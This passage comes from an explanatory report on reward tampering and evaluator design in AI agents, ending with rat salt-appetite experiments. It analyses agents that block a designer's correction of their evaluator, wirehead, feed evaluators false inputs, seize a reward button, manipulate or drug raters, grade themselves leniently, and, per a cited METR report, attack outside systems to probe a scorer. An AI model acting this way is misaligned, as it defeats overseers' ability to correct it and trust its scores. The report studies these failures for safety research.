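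The advantage reverses when the evaluator is wrong and a person wants to fix it. Suppose the designer has set the rock parameter to +1 by mistake, and the agent has put all four objects in the goal area and is earning 4 points per step. The designer is about to flip the parameter back, with 50 steps left in which the change would matter. The TI-considering agent predicts that after the change it will push the rocks out, leaving one diamond. Its current evaluator gives that goal area 1 point per step instead of 4, so the agent could gain up to 150 points by keeping the designer away from the tile. The TI-ignoring agent assumes that it will leave the rocks where they are whatever the designer does, so it predicts no gain from interfering and lets the designer make the correction.

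The TI-considering agent corresponds to the realistic agent in the earlier paper, and the TI-ignoring agent to the ignorant one. Everitt and colleagues presented ignorance mainly as a danger, because an ignorant agent may damage itself. In the later work, ignorance is also a way to build an agent that accepts correction.

### Reading the incentive from a causal diagram

Everitt and Hutter find these incentives by drawing *causal influence diagrams*, with squares for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for all other variables. Arrows run from causes to effects, and dotted arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it makes that decision. An agent has an incentive to tamper with a variable if a path of arrows runs from one of its actions through that variable to its reward, and the path doesn't go through another of its decisions after the variable. If it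 did, the agent might want to influence the variable only to get better information.

For the evaluator at the next step, the paths are as follows:

| Design | Path from the agent's action through the next evaluator to its reward |
|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learner | Action → next evaluator → reward |
| TI-considering | Action → next evaluator → next action → later state → reward |
| TI-ignoring | None, in the diagram of what the agent believes |

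Current-evaluator planning removes the direct arrow from the next evaluator to the reward, because the current evaluator does the scoring. For the TI-considering agent, a longer path remains through its next action. That action may be chosen using a different evaluator, so Everitt and Hutter treat it as a different agent's decision, which makes the path count as an incentive.

The TI-ignoring agent needs two diagrams, one for the real world and one for its beliefs. The real-world diagram is the same as the TI-considering agent's. The belief diagram has no arrow from the next evaluator to the next action, because the agent believes it will choose that action to serve the current evaluator. The agent avoids tampering because of this false belief, so a designer has to make sure that it doesn't learn the truth.

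Some training methods may lead to the TI-ignoring or TI-considering version without being designed to. Q-learning updates its estimates as if the agent will take the best available action next, which is close to the TI-ignoring assumption. SARSA, a related method, uses the action the agent actually takes next, so its estimates can include the effects of a changed evaluator. Everitt and Hutter suggest it may be naturally TI-considering.

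The diagrams also show that the argument assumes no arrow runs directly from the next evaluator to the state of the world. That assumption fails if other agents can read the evaluator and react to it. For example, if a trader deals only with agents whose evaluators penalise breaking promises, an agent that wants the deal has a reason to change its evaluator, even when it scores the result with its current evaluator.

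### Accepting a correction and keeping it possible

An agent that doesn't resist correction may still make correction impossible. Everitt and Hutter call an agent *weakly corrigible* if it has no incentive to stop the user from updating its objective. A *strongly corrigible* agent also has an incentive to preserve the user's ability to do so, for instance by repairing a broken communication channel. It avoids hard-to-reverse changes that the user might later object to.

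TI-ignoring agents are only weakly corrigible. Suppose one of them can start a diamond-making process that nobody can stop. The user wants a million diamonds, and more than that would be harmful. Even if the agent knows this and predicts that the user will change its evaluator after the millionth diamond, it starts the process, because its current evaluator gives a point for every diamond. The user can then update the agent freely, but doing so won't stop the process.

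A designer can use the evaluator to make up partly for the agent's missing caution. If the current evaluator subtracts points for stepping on the parameter tiles, a TI-ignoring agent will walk around them. In a small grid, the designer can list everything the agent should leave alone. Everitt and Hutter consider it an open question whether anyone can do this reliably in a more complex environment.

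### False inputs and the delusion box

Current-evaluator planning removes the benefit of altering the evaluator, but an agent can still gain by giving it false inputs. Suppose the evaluator counts objects in pictures from a camera above the goal area. The agent could glue a photograph of ten diamonds over the lens, and the unchanged evaluator would return 10 points per step, compared with 1 for the real diamond. The theorem about realistic agents doesn't protect against this. Everitt and colleagues note that their chess player might leave its utility function alone and still reprogram the board to report wins.

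Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study this with a *delusion box*, which lets an agent replace its observations with any others it likes. They compare agents that seek reward, a goal, correct predictions or knowledge. According to the wiki entry *delusion box*, they argue that many simple agents would use it. A reinforcement learner's utility depends only on its inputs, so it would choose the inputs that indicate the most reward, regardless of the effect on the rest of the world. An agent that seeks correct predictions could give itself observations that never change. An agent that seeks knowledge has less to gain, because it learns little from observations it chose itself.

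Hibbard proposed a remedy in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). The utility function scores what the agent believes about the world instead of what it observes:

1. The agent learns a model of its environment from its past actions and observations.
2. It uses the model to work out what state the world is probably in.
3. The utility function scores that state.

The agent knows that it has glued a photograph over the lens, and its model predicts that the picture will look the same whatever is in the goal area. If the goal area is empty, the plan scores 0. The agent couldn't learn that the area is empty from the picture alone, because ten real diamonds would produce the same picture. So Hibbard's utility function has to depend on the agent's actions as well as its observations.

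Everitt and Hutter combine this remedy with current-evaluator planning. Their agent scores future beliefs with its current evaluator and works out those beliefs with its current model of the world. Otherwise the agent could plan to damage its own model so that it would later believe in ten diamonds that weren't there.

This remedy makes the evaluator harder to write, because the agent hasn't yet learned the model when the designer defines the utility function. The designer therefore can't know which parts of the model will represent diamonds.

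The remedy also requires an accurate model. If the agent doesn't understand that a photograph can block a lens, it will believe the ten diamonds are there and give itself 10 points. In the note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard replies that agents with inaccurate models will have much simpler accidents first. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This answers the objection for agents that are wrong about everyday objects, but an agent could understand those and still be wrong about its own sensors.

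### When a person is the evaluator

*Wireheading* means raising one's reward signal directly, as rats did in experiments that let them stimulate their own brains' pleasure centre. Observation-utility agents solve what Demski calls the *easy problem* of wireheading. It is easy because the designer can build the evaluator into the agent, and the agent can then apply it to any imagined future. The *hard problem* is getting an agent to pursue what a person wants when nobody can write that down as a function.

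Suppose the tidying robot imagines slipping its owner a drug that makes every room seem wonderful. The drugged owner would rate the living room 10, but the present owner would be horrified by the plan. Current-evaluator planning needs the present owner's judgment of the plan, but the robot has to predict it from ratings the owner gave after the robot had acted. A model that fits those ratings well will predict the drugged owner's rating of 10.

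Everitt and Hutter add two people to the rocks and diamonds example to show how an agent can exploit such feedback. The user's true values for diamonds and rocks are now each −1 or +1 with equal chance, and the agent doesn't know which. It can ask an expert, who gives the true values, or a fool, who always answers +1 for both. It then collects whatever is worth having according to the answer.

With one diamond and three rocks, the expert's answer leads to an average of 0.5 points per step for the diamond and 1.5 for the rocks, or 2 in total. After the fool's answer, the agent brings in everything.

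| Person asked | Average reward per step by the agent's estimate | Average true value per step |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2 | 2 |
| Fool | 4 | 0 |

An agent that takes the feedback at face value and maximises the resulting reward asks the fool.

The two versions of current-evaluator planning both avoid this, but neither makes the agent look for good advice. In a variant where the expert and the fool chase the agent, the TI-considering agent runs from both. Once one of them catches it and changes the agent's estimate, it runs only from the other. The TI-ignoring agent doesn't run, but it doesn't seek out the expert either. It learns from whomever it happens to meet, so the designer has to make sure it is much more likely to meet the expert.

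An agent can do better by treating the user's values as a fact about the world and the feedback as evidence of that fact. The fool gives the same answer whatever the truth is, so his answer tells the agent nothing. Asking the fool then has an expected value of 0 and asking the expert has an expected value of 2, and the agent goes to the expert. In general, if θ is one possibility for the user's values, then for any policy π

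$$\mathbb{E}\left[P(\theta\mid\text{future evidence})\mid\pi\right] = P(\theta)$$

The agent can plan to become better informed, but not to shift its own belief towards the values that are easiest to satisfy.

Dewey's own proposal for learning values has a similar form. As *Value learners & wireheading* explains, the agent has a probability for each of many utility functions and updates these probabilities as it gains experience. It scores every possible future with the probabilities it would have if that future came about:

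$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_h P(h\mid a)\sum_U P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

Whether this agent tampers depends on how it calculates P(U | h). If it believes whatever anyone tells it, asking the fool would make it certain that rocks are good, so the plan scores 4. If it knows how the fool behaves, the same plan scores 0.

The designer therefore has to tell the agent how likely each answer is under each possible set of values, including for every way the agent could influence the answer. Everitt and Hutter point out that the agent can't learn this from its data, because it never observes the user's true values to compare with the answers. Describing someone who always agrees is easy, but it is much harder to specify how a suggestive question or months of flattery would change a user's answers.

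Another of their designs relies on a *safe policy*, a way of behaving that the designer trusts. The agent predicts what its evaluator would have become if it had followed the safe policy, and uses that evaluator to score the plan it is considering. If the safe policy is to visit the expert, the agent gains nothing by asking the fool. But it still has to infer what the expert would have told it, so it needs the same knowledge of how people's answers depend on their values.

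### An agent unsure what its own utility function returns

Tampering can become attractive again even when the designer has fully specified the utility function. Demski considers an agent that has such a function but is unsure what it returns. For example, the function might take a day to evaluate one imagined future, while the agent has to compare a thousand futures in a minute. The agent then has to estimate the function's output, and the obvious way to learn to do so is from earlier runs.

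Those results don't show whether the agent should learn to predict the value that its present function assigns to a future or the number that its utility program will output in that future. The two are the same as long as the program works as intended, so either would fit the training data. They differ for a future in which the agent has replaced the program with one that always outputs 10. If the agent has learned to predict the program's output, it will score that future at 10, just as a reinforcement learner would.

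The framework in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* includes predictions of the agent's own evaluations. The agent adds the values it has computed in the past to its record of observations and learns one model that predicts both. The model therefore represents evaluations like any other events in the world, with causes that a plan can influence.

The designer can reduce the risk by withholding information from the estimator. Suppose the agent trains the estimator only on runs of the original program, and the estimator's input includes the objects in the goal area but not the state of the program. Suppose also that the designer freezes the estimator before the agent acts. The estimator then gives a goal area full of rocks the same score whether or not the agent has replaced the program.

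The frozen estimator still makes errors, as the tidying robot's reward model did when it gave a score of 12 to a plan worth −5. Checking a doubtful estimate takes a day. If the agent trains the estimator on the new result, it also has to confirm that the original program produced that result.

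## Whether a learned reward model becomes the agent's own goal

The argument that an agent will tamper with its reward assumes that the agent plans to maximise whatever its evaluator will return. Training with rewards may not produce such an agent. A tidying robot that has earned high ratings for clear floors might end up with the goal of clear floors, high ratings, or both. We could tell which from its behaviour only if it found a way to get one without the other.

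### Demski and Byrnes on access to the evaluator

In an online discussion, Demski pointed out that a planner with access to its reward function doesn't need a separate value function, because it can add up the rewards along each rollout. Byrnes replied that an agent whose reward depends on a person's reaction doesn't have that access.

Demski answered that designers should still make the evaluator directly accessible. He meant this as advice on safe design, regardless of what people actually build. He thought learning the reward function was "asking for trouble" because it can give the agent a reason to tamper, but conceded that hard-coding the function was also asking for trouble.

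Byrnes objected that his agent doesn't work the way Demski feared. When it compares plans, it scores them with its predictor as it stands at that moment. If θ_t stands for the predictor's parameters at time t, the score of a plan is

$$\text{score}_t(\pi) = \sum_{k=1}^{H}\gamma^{\,k-1}\,\hat R(\hat s_k;\theta_t)$$

The parameters θ_t stay fixed during the search. The evaluator returns a reward only after the agent has acted, and training then changes θ_t to θ_{t+1}. Byrnes therefore compares the learned predictor to the agent's utility function, and the evaluator to an outsider who occasionally edits that function. He was writing about a learned value function, but the argument is the same for a reward model.

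The formula is the same as in current-evaluator planning, except that the learned predictor replaces the evaluator. Suppose the robot's predictor gives low scores to rooms with toys on the floor. A plan to leave the toys there and hold down the owner's approval button then gets a low score, even if the robot knows that the button presses would later retrain its predictor. But if the predictor has learned to give high scores to button presses, the same formula favours pressing the button. Byrnes accepts that his agent could want its reward signal, and compares it to people, only some of whom are hedonists.

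Demski found this reasonable but called the whole approach a mess, because it is hard to see what evidence would rule out that the agent wants the reward itself. He would hesitate to rely on rewards as the only kind of feedback. Byrnes didn't defend the design as a good idea, but he thinks people may build it because it could work.

They also discussed how accurate the predictor would have to be. Demski suggested that being right on average isn't enough, and that the probability of a catastrophically wrong prediction must be zero or very low. Byrnes proposed an easier target for an agent that does nothing whenever all its options score below zero. Its predictor can be wrong about a great deal as long as it gives every catastrophic action a negative score. A robot that scored drugging its owner at −1, when −1,000 would be closer to the truth, would still not do it. The predictor must also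 score enough useful actions above zero, or the robot will do nothing.

### Desires and the process that edits them

*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* expands on Byrnes's reply. The agent starts with a model of the world and no desires. A separate process, which Byrnes imagines as a little demon, compares how much the agent desired an outcome with the reward it received, and edits the desire to reduce the difference. If the agent's desire for an outcome is 10 and the reward is −5, the difference is −15. A process that corrects a fifth of the difference each time would lower the desire to 7, and then to 4.6 if the outcome brought the same reward again.

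This process is simple and contains no information about what the desires refer to or what determines the reward. It might just raise or lower the desirability of whatever the agent was thinking about at the time, or adjust a neural network with the usual training methods.

Such a system, made up of the agent and the editing process, tends towards higher reward as a whole because the edits keep bringing the agent's desires closer to the rewards. The agent by itself, however, plans to satisfy its current desires.

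An agent that understands this arrangement may want to stop the edits, much as a realistic agent protects its utility function. Byrnes compares this to how he feels about changes to his own brain. He wouldn't mind coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would mind very much if he gradually stopped loving his children. By default, he expects the agent to sabotage the editing process as soon as it can. A designer could try to prevent this by making the agent want the editing to continue. That would take either very precise rewards or tools for finding the concept of editing inside the agent's network, so that the designer can set its desirability by hand. Byrnes thinks hiding the process from the agent or protecting it with computer security is less promising.

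Byrnes prefers a variation that trains several separate predictions and combines them with a simple, readable formula. The tidying robot might predict how clear the floor will be, how many things will break and how long the work will take. The owner could then raise the penalty for broken things and see the effect on the robot's next plan, without waiting for the robot to learn from new ratings. This design lies between the two that this report compares, because the robot learns the predictions but can call the formula. Byrnes has no detailed proposal for which predictions to include or how to train them.

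### Why the agent may come to want tidy rooms

Byrnes distinguishes a weak desire for reward, which competes with other desires, from a strong one, which excludes all others. He expects the weak kind to be the more likely problem. The strong kind would require the editing process to remove desirability from everything in the agent's model of the world except the reward signal.

Byrnes gives several reasons why even a weak desire for reward may not develop. If the process mainly credits what the agent was thinking about just before an unexpected reward, the reward signal comes too late to get much of the credit. The process may also favour predictions that depend simply on what the agent senses, so it could give more weight to the sight of a clear floor than to an abstract idea such as "my reward signal". Byrnes is unsure how this would work, and the same preference could favour a floor that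 only looks clear.

The reason he calls "Finders Keepers" is easier to check with numbers. Once the agent can predict a reward accurately, there is no error left, so the process makes no more edits. Whatever predicted the reward first keeps the credit. Suppose the owner gives a reward of 10 by pressing an approval button, and the robot's desire for an outcome is

$$\hat R = w_{\text{floor}}\cdot(\text{floor clear}) + w_{\text{button}}\cdot(\text{button pressed})$$

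After each attempt, the process changes the weight of every feature that was present by a tenth of the prediction error. If the owner always presses the button when the floor is clear, and the robot learns about floors before it knows about the button, w_floor will already have reached 10 when the robot discovers what the button does. Its predictions are still right, so w_button stays at 0. A plan in which the robot leaves the toys on the floor and presses the button itself therefore scores 0.

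A robot that knows about both from the start gives them equal credit, and each weight rises to 5. It expects 10 from tidying honestly and 5 from pressing the button itself. If the effort of tidying also subtracts 6 points, the honest plan drops to 4 and the robot presses the button.

The first predictor also has to be accurate to keep its weight. If the owner forgets to press the button one time in five, a robot that knows only about floors settles on a w_floor of about 8, the average reward. Once it learns to anticipate the button, the next press produces an error of 2, which adds 0.2 to both weights. The next time the owner forgets, the robot predicts 8.2 and gets nothing, which lowers w_floor by 0.82 and leaves w_button unchanged. With enough repetition, w_floor approaches 0 and w_button approaches 10. The robot then wants the button pressed, because the button predicts the rewards better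 than the floor does.

Timing gives no protection in this last case if the robot thinks of the button before the owner presses it. Among other precautions, Byrnes suggests holding w_button at 0, which a designer could do if they could find the representation of the button in the robot's network. He concludes that a robot with a literal reward button might or might not want to take it from its owner, but he still advises against building such a robot.

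### Reward as a cause of goals

Dewey had written that reinforcement learners, by definition, act to maximise the rewards they expect to observe. A commenter on one of Demski's essays thought this was probably wrong about reinforcement learning in general. In the commenter's view, reward shapes what an agent wants but doesn't have to be the agent's goal, so designers should ask which sequence of rewards would produce good values.

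Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, developed this position in 2022. He asks readers to replace the word "reward", which suggests pleasure, with "cognition-updater". Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, such as those for recognising trash and reaching for it. Thoughts about the button have played no part in the robot's successes, so training has not strengthened them. If the robot later works out what the button does, it can predict that pressing the button would make it care about button presses and neglect trash, so a robot that cares about trash has a reason not to press it.

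Turner argues that the standard proofs that reinforcement learning finds the policy with the highest reward don't settle the question. The proofs assume conditions under which any large reward, even a drug on the other side of the world, eventually influences the whole policy. A real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself, so real agents don't explore that way and may never find the drug.

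Another argument is that trained agents must want reward because training selects for agents that get a lot of it. Turner replies that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that pursue reproductive success as such. Selecting for reward selects equally for whatever always accompanies it. If an agent is rewarded for reaching a goal that happens to be the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

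Turner wrote mainly about model-free methods, which strengthen successful actions without planning ahead. He expects many planners to be similar, but not AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers all possible sequences of actions and would maximise reward. He suspects that the deciding factor is how much of its computation an agent uses for search when it acts. Critics replied that reward is the target of an agent that plans by adding up expected rewards, at least if its estimates are accurate. One also argued that an imaginative planner is more likely to think of seizing its reward signal. Turner advises keeping the reward button out of the agent's reach until it can foresee what pressing it would do. But a planner can imagine pressing the button without ever having tried it, and may choose to do so if its reward model scores the action highly, even if training never strengthened that action.

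Byrnes's formula reconciles much of this. The kind of planner he describes maximises predicted reward, but the prediction uses the predictor's current parameters. Whether the planner favours tampering therefore depends on how the current predictor scores it.

### Why feedback can't settle the matter

Demski agreed with the commenter about Dewey's definition and called it a false explanation of why wireheading is a concern. He worries that no feedback can count against an agent that has correctly understood where its feedback comes from. Such an agent will always predict the rewards at least as well as an equally competent agent with any other theory.

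For example, one theory of the tidying robot's reward is that it gets 10 for a tidy room, and another is that it gets 10 whenever someone presses the button.

| What happens | Reward | Prediction from "tidy room" | Prediction from "button pressed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot tidies and the owner presses the button | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The robot doesn't tidy and nobody presses the button | 0 | 0 | 0 |
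| The robot tidies and the owner forgets the button | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| The robot doesn't tidy but presses the button itself | 10 | 0 | 10 |

When the robot couldn't tell whether its owner valued a clear floor or toys in their box, one rating of a room with only one of these features was enough to settle the question. Here, no rating can show that the reward is for the tidy room rather than the button press, because every rating reaches the robot through the button. The designer could cancel the reward whenever the robot presses the button itself. But the theory that reward follows uncancelled button presses would then fit all the data, and it would still predict reward for any way of pressing the button that the designer failed to notice.

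*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* similarly argues that when people send a large reward to show that something in the world satisfies them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this. The agent then has a reason to intervene in how it receives its reward. The paper discusses possible remedies, including short planning horizons, imitation of people and risk aversion, and raises concerns about each.

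The commenter answered that designers can control when an agent learns about its training. If the agent already values diamonds when it learns how its rewards arise, little error remains and later training may hardly change it, as in Byrnes's "Finders Keepers". Demski disagreed, with low confidence, because some theory of large neural networks suggests that all the hypotheses are present from the start and that the order of the evidence matters little. He thought this might be truer of language models than of reinforcement learning. The commenter objected that this argument proved too much, because order would matter if an agent could switch off its own learning. An agent that already values diamonds could do so after learning about its training, and no further evidence could then change its values.

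They also disagreed about whether trained agents have any theory of where their reward comes from. A robot with only habits triggered by particular situations can't reason from "reward follows the button" to a plan for pressing it. Demski's argument therefore shows that rewards alone can't rule out an agent that wants the button pressed, but it doesn't show how likely training is to produce one.

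He also gave a practical reason for working out the theory before training. A designer might punish an agent for interfering with its reward circuitry and reward it for leaving the circuitry alone. The agent could still manipulate the people who give the rewards, even though this training seems to deal with wireheading.

### Searching for plans that an evaluator rates highly

An agent can find plans that its evaluator scores too highly without altering the evaluator. Turner and Garrett Baker argued in 2022 against any design in which one part of a system proposes plans solely to get a high score from another part, the *grader*. The search for high scores will find inputs that fool the grader, even if the grader doesn't exist as a physical object.

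One thought experiment compares two children. The first child's mother has taught him to care about working hard, while the second child's mother has taught him to care about what she would evaluate as working hard. At first both behave well. But the second mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and her son's model of her rates plans slightly higher if they involve spending time near the teacher. The boy starts to work a little less and linger around the gym. As he gets cleverer, he finds stranger plans, such as making a series of scribbles on a blackboard that his model of her rates at 10 million, when a good day at school gets 8 or 9. The first child has no reason to look for such plans because they don't involve any work.

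Turner and Baker describe this as the optimizer's curse at its maximum strength. A person choosing among three research projects may misjudge one because of a grumpy mood, with little loss. But a search through every possible sequence of actions will find the plan whose rating has the most extreme error.

We can split the overestimate of a plan into two parts to see whether this argument applies equally to both designs. Let Ĝ be the learned model's score for a plan π, G the evaluator's score, and U what the plan is worth to the designer. Then

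$$\hat G(\pi) - U(\pi) = \left[\hat G(\pi) - G(\pi)\right] + \left[G(\pi) - U(\pi)\right]$$

An agent with a learned model can exploit errors in both brackets, while an agent that calls its evaluator has no error in the first, as long as it describes the plan's outcome correctly. For the plan that broke the vase, calling the evaluator would have removed an error of 17. If the robot drugs its owner, the evaluator returns 10 for something the owner would have valued at, say, −20. This error of 30 is in the second bracket, so predicting the owner's rating perfectly doesn't reduce it.

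The argument therefore applies to called evaluators too, but its strength depends on the evaluator. In one of Turner and Baker's examples, a group of enhanced people spends 5,000 years judging a single plan. Turner and Baker expect that some long sequence of actions would impair all of these judges and make them return a huge number. But if the evaluator is a bug-free proof checker and the user wants a valid proof of a given statement, the second bracket is zero for every candidate, as long as the search can only propose proofs. Turner and Baker argue that even a grader for a simple goal, such as playing noughts and crosses, would fail against a superintelligent search through a large space of real-world plans, which includes far more than legal moves.

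They doubt that a better grader would solve the problem. Leike and colleagues assume that judging a plan is easier than producing one. That may normally be true, but perhaps not when the plan's author knows how the grader works and designs the plan to mislead it. Accepting any plan that scores above a threshold doesn't help if many bad plans also score above it.

### Replies to the argument against graders

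Turner's alternative is an agent whose values guide its search, including which plans it thinks of. One critic replied that the designer could fail at this too. If training gives the agent subtly wrong values, a capable agent will choose plans that serve those values, and the results may be as bad as with a faulty grader. Turner's supporters point out that realistic agents compare two or three plans rather than searching through all of them. The critic answered that the question is then how the agent came up with those two or three.

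Another debate concerned *actor-critic* agents, in which one network (the actor) is trained to choose actions and another (the critic) to estimate how good those actions are. A defender of Turner's view argued that the actor doesn't search for whatever the critic would rate highest. On this view, if the critic would overrate counterfeit money but the agent never made any during training, nothing the actor has learned would lead it to counterfeit.

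The opponent replied with the example of a critic that slightly overvalues blue diamonds. During training, the critic reinforces actions that lead to blue diamonds more strongly, so the actor learns to care about blueness. If a capable actor later finds a bucket of blue paint, it may start to paint its diamonds. The critic's error has become part of the actor's own goals, even though the actor never searched for plans that fool the critic. The opponent also saw no reason to expect an agent's limited search to miss exactly the harmful plans, since a better model of the world would help the agent find both good and bad plans.

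These replies weaken Turner's contrast between values and evaluations, but an agent that considers only a few familiar plans is still less likely to consider one that its reward model scores very inaccurately.

### Language models and their scorers

Turner's original argument assumed that early in training an agent has no thoughts about reward for the rewards to strengthen. This may not hold for language models. In 2025 he wrote that he had not understood how training on text could give a model such thoughts from the start, and that training with human feedback may well reinforce them. He regards the question as empirical. A language model resembles the two-weight robot that knew about both the floor and the button from the beginning and gave each half the credit.

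METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had attacked outside systems during an evaluation, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand the evaluation's scorer. An agent whose goal was a high score would behave this way, but so might an agent whose goal was to finish its task, if it needed to know what counted as finished.

A model can also raise its score without reasoning about the scorer, as CodeLlama-13B may have done when it revised programs that it also scored. Choosing the highest-scoring revision is enough to raise the score, so the increase is little evidence of the model's goals.

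Turner defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. This definition suggests a more direct test. A researcher could give a language model a programming problem with a faulty test that rejects the right answer and accepts a wrong one. If the model submits the wrong answer, it may be pursuing the reward, or it may have interpreted the user's request as passing the test. The researcher would therefore have to state clearly that the user wants a correct program, and would also have to repeat the choice in many different settings. A model that kept submitting the right answer would not be a reward optimizer in those settings, though it might still give the reward some weight.

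Models that grade their own work are harder to interpret. If the grade determines the reward, lenient grading earns more reward, so training will strengthen it whether or not the model has any concept of reward. Comparing such a model with one whose grades don't affect its reward could show that the link between grade and reward causes the leniency, but not that the model wants reward, because a habit of generous grading would produce the same results.

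## What animals and people do when they imagine an outcome

A rat on its way to a food tray has a problem much like the tidying robot's. Its evaluator is the set of brain circuits that respond to the taste once the food is in its mouth, and until then the rat can only imagine the food. Its brain could run those same circuits on the taste it expects, or rely on how good such food has been before. Both methods usually give the same answer, but they differ when the body's needs change and the animal needs something it has always disliked.

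### Rats that suddenly want salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, created such a change with salt. They put 12 rats in a chamber where a metal lever sometimes came out of the wall with a sound. A tube then squirted a 9 percent salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, came before a squirt of sugar solution, and nothing followed a third lever. Nothing the rats did, including touching a lever, caused or prevented a squirt. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

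The experimenters then injected two drugs that produce the brain signals of severe sodium deficiency, a state the rats had never been in. The next day they presented the levers again without any squirts, so the rats could not discover that salt now tasted good.

The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and within seconds they were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They pressed it over 1,000 percent more than on any previous day. Their interest in the sugar lever didn't change, and they still ignored the third lever. Over 80 percent of the rats also stuck out their tongues or licked their paws while the salt lever was out, as rats do when something tastes good.

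When the squirts resumed later that day, the rats showed 40 times as many signs of pleasure at the salt as on any earlier day. Tasting the salt did not make the lever any more attractive. Five days later, after their sodium had been restored, the rats had partly gone back to avoiding the lever, although they had not tasted the strong solution again.

The sample was only twelve rats, but essentially all of them changed their behaviour immediately. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that earlier experience with the sugar lever may have helped another metal lever become attractive. An older experiment without levers gave a similar result. In *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats*, Stouffer and White (2005) let rats drink salt solution in one compartment and water in another. When later tested with nothing to drink in either, rats short of sodium preferred the salt compartment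 and normal rats preferred the water compartment, and these preferences switched when the experimenters reversed the rats' needs.

### Why past rewards don't predict this

If each squirt of salt gave a reward of −5, a rat that keeps a single value for the lever would store −5, and an injection would not change that value. *Reward Bases* (2024) makes this point about temporal-difference learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning.

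A learned reward model that takes the sodium level as an input does no better, because all its training examples come from a rat with plenty of sodium. Its predictions might stay the same when sodium is low, or they might become less certain. Uncertainty could make a rat explore more, but then it should have explored the third lever too.

An agent that can call its evaluator doesn't have this difficulty. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) models salt appetite with a *drive function*, which measures how far the body is from its ideal state. In a simple version, the drive is the squared distance between the sodium level h and its ideal h*, and the reward for taking in an amount x is the resulting fall in the drive:

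$$R = (h^*-h)^2 - (h^*-h-x)^2$$

If the ideal salt level is 100 and a mouthful adds 10, the reward is 0 − 100 = −100 for a rat already at 100, and 400 − 100 = 300 for a rat at 80. A rat that could apply this formula to an imagined mouthful would want the salt the first time it was short of salt.

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, instead adjust the learned value of a cue by the state of the body. Robinson and Berridge apply the model to their rats. For a cue with learned reward r and a state factor κ, the motivation it produces is

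$$\tilde V(s_t) = r_t + \log\kappa + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

In the training state, κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the learned value r does not change. If r is −2 and the new state raises κ to 150, the first two terms, r + log κ, add up to about 3, a change of sign that multiplying r by a positive factor could not produce.

But κ can't rise for every cue, or the sugar lever and the third lever would have become more attractive too. The brain must therefore have stored what the salt lever predicted as well as how unpleasant that was. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the rats used a sensory memory of saltiness, which their brains re-evaluated in the new state.

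### A learned prediction and a fixed circuit

Byrnes (2020), in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, suggests how a brain could do this. A learned predictor reports that salt is coming, and an innate circuit determines whether salt is good for the animal at that moment:

1. Whenever the rat tastes salt, the taste signal trains the predictor. It learns which patterns of activity in the cortex tend to come just before that taste.
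2. When the rat sees the lever, or merely thinks of it, the same patterns recur and the predictor signals that it expects salt.
3. A circuit deeper in the brain combines this expectation with the current need for sodium and sends out a positive or negative reward signal.
4. If the signal is positive, the rat pursues the idea.

Let p be the strength of the expectation and w the weight that the innate circuit gives to salt, so the signal is w × p. Suppose p is 0.9 for the salt lever and 0 for the others. In a well-fed rat with w = −5, the signal for the salt lever is −4.5. When the injections change w to +5, that signal becomes +4.5, while the signal for the other levers stays at 0. The rat can learn everything it needs for this while it still finds salt disgusting.

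Commenters objected that merely thinking of salt shouldn't be rewarding. Byrnes agreed and made the reward depend on changes in expectation. The rat gets a reward when it starts thinking about getting salt and loses that reward if it drops the idea, much as the bonuses in SLOPE cancel when a robot steps back.

He also considered having the brain reward the cortex for reporting that it tastes salt. The cortex might then learn to report salt whenever the body needs it, even when the rat isn't thinking about salt. A separate predictor that learns only from the taste signal wouldn't be rewarded for these false reports.

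One commenter offered a simpler explanation, that the rat's planner can evaluate its reward function in any state, as many planning algorithms assume. Byrnes replied that the real reward depends on thousands of pain receptors, hormones and calculations by millions of neurons, and he couldn't see how a brain would run all this for a hypothetical case. He also thought there was good evidence that the brain chooses actions using predictions it has learned from past rewards.

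His own proposal still has a fixed circuit score imagined outcomes, so the disagreement is partly about how much information the circuit can use. He proposes that it receives a few predicted quantities, such as the taste of salt, and can't process a whole imagined scene.

Another possibility is that the genome supplies ready-made modules for diet and navigation. Byrnes doubts this because he can't see how an arbitrary fact about a lever would get into such a module. Another commenter suggested that older parts of the brain could manage without the cortex, but Byrnes predicted that rats without a cortex would fail the test.

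*Reward Bases* relies more on learning. Its agent learns a separate value for each kind of reward, then adds them up with weights m that depend on current needs:

$$V(s) = \sum_i m_i V_i(s)$$

If the weight for salt changes from negative to positive, every cue for salt changes value at once. Like Byrnes's proposal, this works only if the brain predicts salt separately from everything else.

### Rats that have to taste the food first

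The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine found that rats often don't adjust immediately to a new need. In an experiment that Byrnes (2024) describes in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar solution and pull a chain for food pellets. Dickinson and Balleine then tested them when they were thirsty but not hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected. The rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain, although sugar solution would have relieved their thirst. Other rats that had previously drunk the solution while thirsty pressed the lever much more.

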